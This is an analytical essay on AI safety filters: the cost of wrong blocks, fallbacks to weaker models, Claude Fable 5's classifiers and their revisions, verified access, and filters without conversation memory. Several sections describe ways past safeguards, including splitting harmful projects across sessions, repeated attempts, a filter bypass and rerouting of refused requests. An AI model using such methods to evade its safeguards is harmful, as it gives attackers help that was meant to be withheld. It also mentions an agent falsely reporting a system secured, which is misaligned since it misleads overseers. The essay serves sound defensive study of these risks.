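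If a freely available model is as good as a filtered one, the filter prevents little harm, because attackers lose nothing by switching. But defenders can switch too, so a wrong block does them little harm. Defenders are at a disadvantage only if switching is harder for them. It often is, because an attacker can choose a model weeks in advance, while a defender may discover in the middle of an attack that the usual model won't help. Hugging Face runs models as its business, but Cisco Talos says most security teams lack the equipment and expertise to run a large one themselves.

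If the filtered model is better than models with public weights, the filter denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Cisco Talos argues that public-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Even if that is right, filters may still stop attackers who can't set up such a model themselves.

Removing the safeguards would also help attackers who pose as defenders. In recent breaches, attackers got models to help by presenting the work as legitimate defence, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. An analyst quoted there argues that providers should change who gets access to which capabilities instead of abandoning the safeguards. OpenAI took such a step after the attack by admitting Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users. Hugging Face writes that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

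### Whether a blocked user can turn elsewhere

A supporter of strict filters can accept that wrong blocks happen and reply that the stakes are unequal. One missed prompt might contribute to a catastrophe, while a blocked user can usually get help elsewhere. Whether this justifies the blocks depends partly on how many users really can. The average cost of a wrong block is

s · d + (1 − s) · L

Here s is the share of blocked users who find an answer elsewhere in time, d is the harm the delay does them, and L is the harm to those who don't find one. Suppose d is 1 unit and L is 1,000. If 99.9% of blocked users find an answer, the average harm is about 2 units. If 95% do, it is about 51, and nearly all of that comes from the other 5%. The reply therefore holds only if almost all blocked users, not just most, have an alternative.

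A doctor treating a poisoned patient can often call a poison centre, ask a colleague or consult a reference book. Hospitals relied on these long before chatbots, so s is probably high. It may be lower in a small clinic at night, or for a doctor who depends on the chatbot and has to find another source while the patient gets worse. A five-minute delay matters little in most consultations but can be fatal if the patient has stopped breathing.

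An incident responder may have fewer options. A colleague or a reference book can explain an unfamiliar command, but reading 17,000 events by hand could take days, and the attacker may still be inside the system. The only quick substitute is another model. In an article for SANS, Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the Hugging Face attack, advises security teams to test one before they need it: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The reply holds up fairly well for a team that follows this advice and pays for a second model, but it is much weaker for a team that discovers the problem during an attack.

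A person can rephrase a refused request, but software that works without supervision may have no way around a block. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent might fail silently and report that it has secured a system that is still exposed, though they didn't test this. Developers can program an agent to try another model after a block, but only if they anticipate the problem.

The claim about catastrophe is most persuasive for weapons that could kill thousands of people. Suppose a death counts as 1,000 units of harm and an attack would kill 10,000 people. Preventing the attack would justify almost 200,000 wrong blocks at 51 units each. But most missed prompts don't lead to an attack, because the model may refuse, or the user may lack the materials or give up. If one miss in 10,000 leads to an attack, preventing a miss justifies only about 20 wrong blocks. Nobody has measured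 that probability, so supporters and critics of a strict filter can disagree even if they expect an attack to kill the same number of people.

Most of MedHarm's categories involve harm to one person or a few people, such as a poisoning. A wrong block that leaves a doctor without an answer could also lead to a patient's death. The provider therefore can't decide whether to block these prompts from the possible size of the harm alone, and needs to know how often wrongly blocking or wrongly allowing them leads to injury or death.

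No study appears to have measured how long wrong blocks delay doctors or incident responders, or whether patients or computer systems suffer as a result, although there may be relevant work in medical journals. Campbell and colleagues list slower incident response among the effects of refusals but don't measure the delay. Their methods describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which could have provided some evidence about outcomes, but they don't report the result. Researchers could test the effect more directly by giving doctors or security staff simulated emergencies, turning the filter on for a randomly chosen half of the participants, and recording how long each group takes to reach the right decision.

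## Responses other than a plain block

A provider can soften a block-or-allow filter by making its verdict finer, with several levels of risk instead of two, or by making the consequence milder, so that the user gets something better than an error message, such as an answer from a weaker model. A provider can make either change without the other, though people often treat them as one improvement.

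| | Flagged prompts get no answer | Flagged prompts get a lesser answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Two verdicts** | A plain block-or-allow filter | Claude Fable 5, which passes flagged prompts to a less capable model |
| **Three or more verdicts** | A filter with a middle category that the developer chooses to block | A filter that allows safe prompts, passes doubtful ones to a weaker model and blocks the rest |

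### Finer verdicts

Qwen3Guard, a family of filters that Alibaba's Qwen team released in September 2025, sorts prompts into safe, controversial and unsafe. The middle category covers content whose harmfulness depends on context, or on which services might reasonably disagree. To find examples, the team trained a strict and a lenient classifier on part of its data, ran both on the rest, and labelled a text controversial if the two classifiers disagreed. The category marks uncertainty about where the line should be rather than a medium amount of harm, so a question about nerve agents could be controversial while a request for a petty insult is plainly unsafe.

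The developer still has to decide what happens to controversial prompts. Treating them as unsafe makes the filter strict, and treating them as safe makes it loose, but either way the filter is back to blocking or allowing each prompt. The category is useful because a children's service and a security company can run the same classifier and handle controversial prompts differently.

Suppose a service treats scores from 0.5 to 0.9 as doubtful. The parent's question about household cleaners, which scored 0.80, is now doubtful, while the nerve-agent request, at 0.98, is unsafe. If the service blocks both, the parent still gets no answer.

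### Milder consequences

With a fallback, the filter stops the main model from answering and sends the prompt to a less capable one. The user gets a complete answer, though perhaps a worse one, and an attacker gets only the help the weaker model can give.

A partial answer leaves out the dangerous details but keeps the rest. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to write such answers, which it calls safe completions. Its earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the prompt. The new training rewards answers for being both safe and helpful, so a model can explain the general principles of a dual-use subject and withhold the exact quantities. The main model writes safe completions, so a filter that blocks the prompt first prevents them, which is why bare blocks reduced safe helpfulness so sharply on MedHarm.

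A service can also ask the user a question, such as what they want to do with the information. This helps people who didn't think to mention their purpose, though someone with a harmful purpose can lie about it. Human review brings better judgment but takes time, and a doctor with a poisoned patient may not be able to wait. If a service flags 1,000 prompts a day and each takes five minutes to review, its reviewers have about 83 hours of work a day between them.

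A milder consequence also changes where the threshold should be. Suppose that for a harmful prompt, an answer from the full model does 1,000 units of harm, an answer from the weaker model does 100, and a block does none. For a harmless prompt, the weaker answer costs the user 2 units and a block costs 10. If p is the probability that the prompt is harmful, the expected costs are:

full answer: 1,000p

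fallback: 100p + 2(1 − p)

block: 10(1 − p)

The full answer is best when p is below about 0.2%, the fallback is best from there to about 7.4%, and a block is best above that. Without a fallback, the provider should block any prompt with p above about 1%. Adding the fallback helps harmless users whose prompts have p between 1% and 7.4%, who would otherwise get nothing. But it hurts those whose prompts fall between 0.2% and 1%, who would otherwise get the full answer. A provider with a fallback has good reason to accept flagging more harmless prompts, because each wrong flag does less damage.

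This calculation combines both changes, since choosing among three responses requires two thresholds. It also assumes that the scores match real probabilities, but the calibration tests of filter models give little reason to expect that.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. The same day, Anthropic released the same underlying model without the cybersecurity filters, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

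The filters were much broader than Anthropic's earlier ones. The company had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but said at the launch that it was no longer certain this was enough. Models had become better at real laboratory problems, and it worried about well-funded groups seeking help with risky research. Mythos 5 had outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable 5 therefore used its fallback for most biology and chemistry requests. The cybersecurity classifiers covered offensive tasks in general, not just writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

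The fallback made being flagged less severe, but the classifier still either flagged a request or didn't, so a prompt just above the threshold lost access to Fable 5 as completely as one far above it. Opus also has its own filters and may block requests redirected from Fable 5. The system therefore has three possible outcomes (an answer from Fable, an answer from Opus, or none), determined by two separate two-way decisions.

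Anthropic explains that after a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and that the flagged request may then trigger another fallback because it is still part of the conversation. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface get a plain block unless they set up a fallback.

### What the 5% figure counts

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts every session in which a classifier fired, whether the user was a pupil or an attacker, so it is not a rate of wrong blocks. Some accounts treat it as one, such as The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, whose headline presents it as a rate of blocked greetings.

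The share of sessions with a trigger does set an upper limit on the share with a wrong one. If fewer than 5,000 of every 100,000 sessions had a trigger, fewer than 5,000 had a wrong one. The real number could be close to that limit or far below it. A session with ten wrong fallbacks also counts the same as a session with one, and the average hides differences between groups of users, such as between biologists and everyone else.

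The 0.05% rate comes from a system that Cunningham and colleagues ran silently in December 2025, six months before Fable 5 existed. Their system covered fewer topics, and they counted individual queries, not sessions. The hundredfold gap between 0.05% and 5% therefore doesn't measure how much stricter Anthropic's filters became.

Anthropic adds to the confusion by using "false positive" in two ways. In the technical report on the later Fable 5.1, it defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Under that definition, a harmless question inside the deliberate margin of safety doesn't count, because the classifier is meant to block it. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes blocked low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives. A false-positive rate calculated with the narrower definition would be lower even if users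 experienced the same blocks.

A direct measurement needs prompts already known to be harmless. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes such a test, which put academic exam questions to Fable 5 and used Opus 4.8 for comparison. It warns that Anthropic can adjust the classifier at any time without changing the model, so a measured rate may soon be out of date. This warning applies to every figure in this section.

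### Limits that users couldn't see

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it hid its interventions from users in only one category, requests related to developing advanced AI models. The model still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less effective. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model's 319-page system card, a document on its safety and testing, also disclosed this safeguard. The company estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

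A hidden limit of this kind can be worse than a block, even though it seems the mildest consequence because the user still gets an answer from the model they chose. A user who sees an error message can rephrase the request, try another model or complain, but one who receives a deliberately weakened answer may build on it or conclude that the problem is too hard.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, found the visible filters frustrating but accepted Anthropic's right to use them. He called the hidden limits "appalling" in a comment that Goldman quotes. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the hidden limits strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

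Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. It apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible. Its revised system card describes an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. The change settled the complaint about secrecy but not the one about the restriction itself. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

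### Testing a model behind a filter

The filters also made it hard for outsiders to measure what Fable 5 could do. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several organisations said they couldn't fully evaluate the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch to Opus in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had produced an answer. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the test's private questions for 30 days.

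Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways, either letting Opus 4.8 answer the flagged questions or counting each one as a failure.

| Test | Opus answers flagged questions | Flagged questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (economically useful tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The filters made almost no difference on the general index. On the science test, Opus's correct answers to flagged questions accounted for 37.6 of the 93.18 points, so the classifiers must have flagged more than a third of an ordinary academic test. The science score ranked second for a user with the fallback and 94th for a developer without it.

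Exam questions may make the fallback look better than it is, because Opus can answer most of them. The loss should be greater on work that only the stronger model can do well. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus. But the diverted tasks may have been harder, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the fallback.

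### The dispute over broad filters

Anthropic's main argument for the broad filters is that they let it release Fable 5 sooner. It says that developing precise filters first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. Biologists lost little compared with that delay, because they would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway.

Anthropic also argues that precise lines are hard to draw in dual-use fields. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic adds that skilled attackers know this and disguise dangerous projects as ordinary research, and that a single mistake in biology could be catastrophic.

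A wide margin also gives some protection when someone finds a way around the filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many such methods unlock only one narrow kind of request. If the filter starts blocking well before requests become dangerous, a method that gets slightly past the boundary allows only requests that are probably harmless.

A test of this argument came three days after the launch. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and in one case to write code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. A group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave approval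 on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the method had reached only routine defensive work inside the margin. This finding supports Anthropic's account of how a margin limits the damage, but it also supports the critics. If Opus 4.8 can do this work, blocking it on Fable 5 and passing it to Opus 4.8 withholds nothing from an attacker. The block is useful only as a buffer around more dangerous requests, and the burden falls on defenders.

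The critics also say the buffer was too wide. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, although he considered the model the best available. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the prospect of a model that would not help with AI research on cancer. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

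The dispute depends largely on what else Anthropic could realistically have done in June. If the only other choice was to hold the model back, the broad filters with a fallback were clearly better for most users and barely worse for biologists. If Anthropic could have released a narrower filter that was just as safe, it wrongly blocked many prompts without making the model any safer. The company produced a much narrower biology filter within two months, but this doesn't show that it could have done so by June 9.

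### How Anthropic revised the filters

Anthropic's first revision made the filters stricter. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. According to the company, in over 99% of cases the classifier stopped the method Amazon had reported. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Later revisions loosened the filters.

| Date (2026) | Change | Anthropic's estimate of the effect |
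|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Narrower cybersecurity filter, with Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session |
| November 9 | Further changes, with Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. Users could then ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still led to a fallback, by then to the newer Opus 5, so Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

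In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, but its later *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it as a reduction in how often the filter fires on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The second would not necessarily reduce all fallbacks by 85%. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 fallbacks came from everyday questions and 100 from research. Cutting the everyday ones by 85% would leave 135, or 235 fallbacks in total, a drop of 76.5%. To cut the total by 85% without changing the research fallbacks, the filter would have to eliminate about 94% of the everyday ones.

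The 60% figure for cybersecurity has a similar problem. Anthropic describes it both as a drop in false positives and as a drop in interventions of every kind. Some of the improvement came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. A filter that permits more kinds of work will intervene less even if its classifier is no more accurate. Anthropic also measured the drop against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably means the stricter ones from July. Part of the 60% may therefore reverse an increase in false positives that Anthropic itself had caused.

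Fewer interventions could also mean more missed harm. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it didn't publish miss rates from before and after the update. It also says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1.

By November, the filters interrupted users much less than in June. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the latest reduction was about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If the successive reductions compound, cybersecurity blocks would have fallen by about 84% since the summer and biology blocks by about 91%. These totals are rough, because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and in different ways.

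Fable 5.2 still passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. It also still blocks most biology research and all penetration testing, in which specialists look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission. Outside those fields, the safeguards can have little effect on performance. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific computing, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%.

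### Verified access

Under verified access, a user proves their identity and profession in advance, and the provider then relaxes the filter for that account. This lets the provider distinguish between two people who send the same words, which a better classifier can't do. In Schwarz's formula, verification supplies part of the context, C, that the prompt's text lacks.

Suppose 1,000 people send the same request to test an exploit, 950 of them defenders and 50 attackers. Without further information, the filter must either let all 50 attackers through or block all 950 defenders. Now suppose a verification programme admits 800 defenders and two attackers. If the filter allows the request only from verified users, it lets two attackers through and wrongly blocks 150 defenders. That is far fewer misses than allowing everyone and far fewer wrong blocks than blocking everyone.

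The remaining 150 defenders may be worse off, however, because attackers made up 5% of the original group but make up 24% of those without verification. A provider that sets its threshold by the probability of harm should now be stricter with everyone who hasn't applied, including defenders who didn't know they would need to.

Anthropic runs one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. The cybersecurity programme started with one level of access and has had three since October 6, 2026, as described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

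| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

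These levels also add finer distinctions, but between users instead of prompts. Some requests remain off limits to everyone, including those for denial-of-service attacks and any with a stated malicious intent. Cycode, a security company in the programme, likewise says that Anthropic always blocks prohibited uses but can permit dual-use work for verified users.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, works on the same principle. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for their teams.

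Verification takes effort as well as time. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's programme need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and confirm that they meet security requirements, which become stricter on December 15, 2026. Anthropic also keeps participants' data by default to monitor for misuse. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

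Many people can't get the access their work requires. Users on the free plan can't apply. An independent penetration tester can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration tests. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Companies need separate approval to use the relaxed filters for their customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model directly.

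In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer explains why he didn't apply for Anthropic's Defense Access programme. He had asked Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. He objected to the programme's wait, its identity check and the loss of any exemption from data retention, and finished the job with an open model, GLM 5.3. Some of his objections are overstated, since Anthropic aims to decide on applications in two days and lets some organisations keep their exemptions. But Anthropic says that nobody needs the programme for everyday secure development, which seems to include fixing one line of one's own code.

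Biologists waited longer for access than security staff. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only after the September release. Anthropic had developed the programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants, and only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations in biomedical research to apply, so the programme had opened further by November 9. Researchers without access still get Opus 5 for most professional questions.

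Anthropic warns verified security staff that they may still face refusals and blocks on permitted work, and the cybersecurity programme leaves the biology filters unchanged. Verification shows who holds an account but not what they intend to do with a particular request, so it can't stop a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen login.

Its usefulness in an emergency depends on when the user applied. A two-day decision is quick for planned work but too slow for someone who first runs into the filter during an attack. Hugging Face, for example, joined OpenAI's programme only after the July break-in.

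## What a filter without memory cannot tell apart

The second criticism of block-or-allow filters is that some can't see the user's earlier messages, even though the service has them. Such a filter can't judge a session as a whole, so it may allow every step of a harmful project, or block a professional who explained her question a few minutes earlier.

### Four scopes

Whether the criticism applies to a filter depends on the filter's scope, which is the text that can affect its verdict. In the table, m_1, m_2, ... are the user's messages in a session, a_1, a_2, ... are the model's answers, and t is the number of the latest message.

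| Scope | What the verdict can depend on | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message | m_t | None |
| Latest exchange | m_t and a_t | None |
| Whole conversation | m_1, a_1, …, m_t, and sometimes a_t | Within one session |
| Several sessions | The current conversation and others from the same user or linked accounts | Across sessions |

Prompt Guard 2 judges only the latest message and, according to *Prompt Guard 2*, isn't designed to judge responses.

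Llama Guard's scope depends on how a developer uses it. The templates in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* include a whole conversation. With the first version's template, the filter assesses the user or the assistant in that conversation, while with later ones it assesses "ONLY THE LAST" message from one of them. Earlier messages can still affect the verdict, but the filter's task is to judge one message, not the project it belongs to. A developer can also leave out the history. Mozilla.ai's library gives Llama Guard one prompt and, optionally, one response, which limits its scope to the latest message or exchange.

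It is less clear whether Anthropic's exchange classifiers use earlier messages. Cunningham and colleagues write that the classifiers first assess the prompt "in isolation", which could mean without the earlier messages or only without the answer. Isak and Dressman (2026) take the second view in *Magnet*, a study of misuse spread over several sessions, and describe the system as checking each new message in the context of the conversation history.

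Anthropic's investigators work across sessions and accounts. The company's *Threat Intelligence* describes how they review suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts. Unlike a prompt filter, they may act only after the user has received the answers.

### The formal argument

Suppose that a filter's verdict V depends only on the latest message:

V = f(m_t)

If two sessions contain the same message, the filter gives it the same verdict in both, whatever came before. If answering is harmful in one session and harmless in the other, the filter must be wrong about one of them.

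For example, two users send the message "Write two sentences advising a week off work for back pain." One asked earlier for help faking a doctor's note, and the other is a doctor preparing template letters. Allowing the message helps the forger, and blocking it leaves the doctor without an answer.

The reasoning is the same as in the argument from identical prompts, but here some of the missing evidence is in a conversation the service already has. The provider can let the filter read that conversation.

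Suppose 1,000 sessions contain the back-pain message and 100 of them belong to forgers. A filter that reads only this message makes at least 100 errors. If 80 of the forgers mentioned their plan earlier, a filter that reads the whole conversation could make as few as 20. The other 20 forgers had conversations that a doctor might also have had, so reading them doesn't help. Information from other sessions might help, but a forger and a doctor can have identical records in those sessions too.

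A wider scope can't raise the lowest possible error rate, because a filter can always ignore the extra text. In practice it can still make a filter worse, for example if the classifier gives too much weight to an alarming word from an hour ago.

A filter that also reads the latest answer gets some of the history indirectly. If a user asks "And what about the second option?", the message contains almost nothing to judge, but the main model has read the earlier messages, so its answer will probably name the option. The formal argument then applies only when both the message and the answer are the same in two conversations. That could easily happen with the forger and the doctor, since two sentences about back pain look much the same in either session.

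### Divided projects and forgotten explanations

The forger doesn't have to mention a plan. One message could ask how clinics lay out their letters, another could ask for the two sentences about back pain, and a third could ask for a polite email to a manager. All three are ordinary office requests, so a filter that judges them separately has little reason to block any of them.

Isak and Dressman measured how much dividing a project helps an attacker. They gave nine models two harmful projects, one involving cybercrime and the other a weapon, and presented the same tasks in three ways. They counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist.

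| How the tasks reached the model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 18.7% |
| One at a time in a single conversation | 26% |
| Each in a separate session | 37.4% |

Success was therefore twice as common with separate sessions as with a single message. The 1,080 attempts were made on models that included recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, dividing the projects made no meaningful difference for two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Isak and Dressman tested each service as a whole, so we can't tell from the results how often a filter, rather than the model, failed to stop an attempt. They used only two projects, so the averages may not apply to other kinds of harm.

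The filter can also make the opposite error and block a harmless question from someone who has already explained why they are asking. Suppose a museum conservator tells a chatbot she is cataloguing nineteenth-century stuffed birds, many of them preserved with arsenic. After several questions about gloves and storage, she asks, "How much arsenic would make someone ill?" A filter that reads only this question may block it. She could repeat her explanation in every message, but she has no obvious reason to, because the model's answers so far have taken her earlier messages into account.

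How much the conservator's explanation should count is debatable, since a poisoner could type the same words. A long, detailed conversation about museum birds is harder to fake than a single sentence, but a patient attacker could still do it. Her case is therefore a weaker argument for memory than the forger's, because a confession of harmful intent is usually good evidence and an innocent explanation is easy to invent.

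### What Irregular's framework leaves out

Irregular, an AI security company, has proposed a way to judge cybersecurity requests that ignores such explanations altogether. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, rate each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
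- how much expertise the answer demonstrates
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such a request

A provider can turn the ratings into rules. A very strict rule would allow only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit to defenders.

The framework excludes stated purposes because they are easy to fake and can distort decisions. In one example, three leading models refused a request but complied when it had a different introduction. If a provider followed this principle, the conservator's explanation wouldn't count even if the filter had read it. The filter would have to rely on how dangerous the answer is and how often people ask for it innocently. Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified professionals wider access, which would help her only if she had applied for it.

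An attacker can get past this approach by dividing an attack into small requests. The framework rates each request by how much it contributes to the whole attack, so a small part receives a low rating. If a policy refuses any request that would do more than 20% of the work, ten requests that each do 10% would all pass, although together they complete the attack.

Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and call their framework "necessary but not sufficient". They add that knowing who sent every request wouldn't solve the problem if the provider still judged each request alone. Their real-world example is GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes extending the framework to sequences of prompts. The full paper predicts that this would improve the detection of divided attacks but not catch them all.

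### Repeated attempts

A stateless filter keeps no record of its own blocks, so it treats a user's fiftieth attempt like the first. If each harmful attempt independently has a 2% chance of getting past the filter, the probability that at least one of n attempts gets past is 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 18% for ten attempts, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. If the service suspended the user after five blocks, that probability would be about 10%, unless the user opened another account.

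It is unrealistic to assume that attempts are independent, and the true probability could be lower or higher. Sending the same blocked prompt 50 times normally achieves nothing, and rewording it may not help much either. Attackers also differ in skill. If half of them have a 4% chance of getting past the filter on each attempt and the other half have no chance, the average is still 2%, but the probability that the filter misses at least one of 50 attempts falls from 64% to about 44%.

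An attacker can learn from each block, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. A prompt that gets past the filter once may work again with a different question, so misses tend to come in groups.

Anthropic's tests with human attackers fit this pattern better than the 2% formula. In about 198,000 attempts against the final system, testers found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. A 2% chance per attempt would have produced about 4,000 successes. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because a vulnerability counted as serious only if it got detailed answers to at least six of eight test questions, which is much harder than getting one prompt past a filter. But because it worked on most of the questions, the person who found it could use it repeatedly.

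Persistence also mattered in tests of an earlier two-stage version. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no attack that worked on all eight questions at close to full detail. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure

Real cases show what a provider can learn by looking beyond single messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified but doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

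In May 2026, a classifier correctly blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute, and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had also built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Finding the platform required evidence from many accounts, not just the blocked request.

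Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic says its classifiers kept this work on its weakest models, where Claude gave mostly clerical help.

A third account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a full grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and the classifier allowed the work. A filter that kept a record of earlier sessions and treated the account's history as one person's would have mixed this customer's requests with everyone else's.

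In the last two cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins, and the biology classifier rarely intervened. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop research on new compounds. A filter with the same policy would presumably have allowed the work even if it had read every earlier message, so these cases are not evidence of a memory problem.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't be the only safeguard in such fields. It also wants to use information about accounts and institutions, and to offer advanced biology capabilities through programmes for trusted users. This supports looking across sessions more than reading a single conversation. But the wider search would also pick up many harmless projects. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary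 civilian science.

The same report has clearer examples of divided work outside biology. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons split its work across sessions so that no single one revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance tools. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer later split the work into smaller sessions, although Anthropic doesn't say how many of those requests succeeded.

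Sometimes even a full conversation doesn't contain enough information to identify misuse. A company used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 people talked to them over two weeks. The operator's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and the deception wasn't apparent from any one exchange. To detect it, a filter would have needed information about how the company advertised its apps.

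These are Anthropic's own accounts of cases it selected as notable, so they can't show how often its filters miss projects split into separate prompts. Press coverage such as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* relies on the company's report and doesn't independently confirm the details.

### Filters that already read the conversation

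One objection to the criticism is that many current filters aren't stateless. This is true of Llama Guard when a developer supplies the conversation history, and Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reports that its training data included multi-turn conversations. The formal argument about single messages doesn't apply to such filters, but they may still miss a divided project even when they have more text.

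In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested filters on 2,653 harmful tasks for AI agents that operate computers. They divided each task into steps that look legitimate on their own, then gave the filters either the first step or all of them.

| Filter | Flagged from the first step | Flagged from all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.11% | 27.03% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.30% | 16.59% |
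| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.36% | 15.30% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.87% | 16.21% |

Every filter flagged far more tasks when it received all the steps, but even Llama Guard missed nearly three-quarters of them. The largest Qwen3Guard did no better than the smallest. Feng and colleagues therefore suspect that the training data is a bigger problem than model size.

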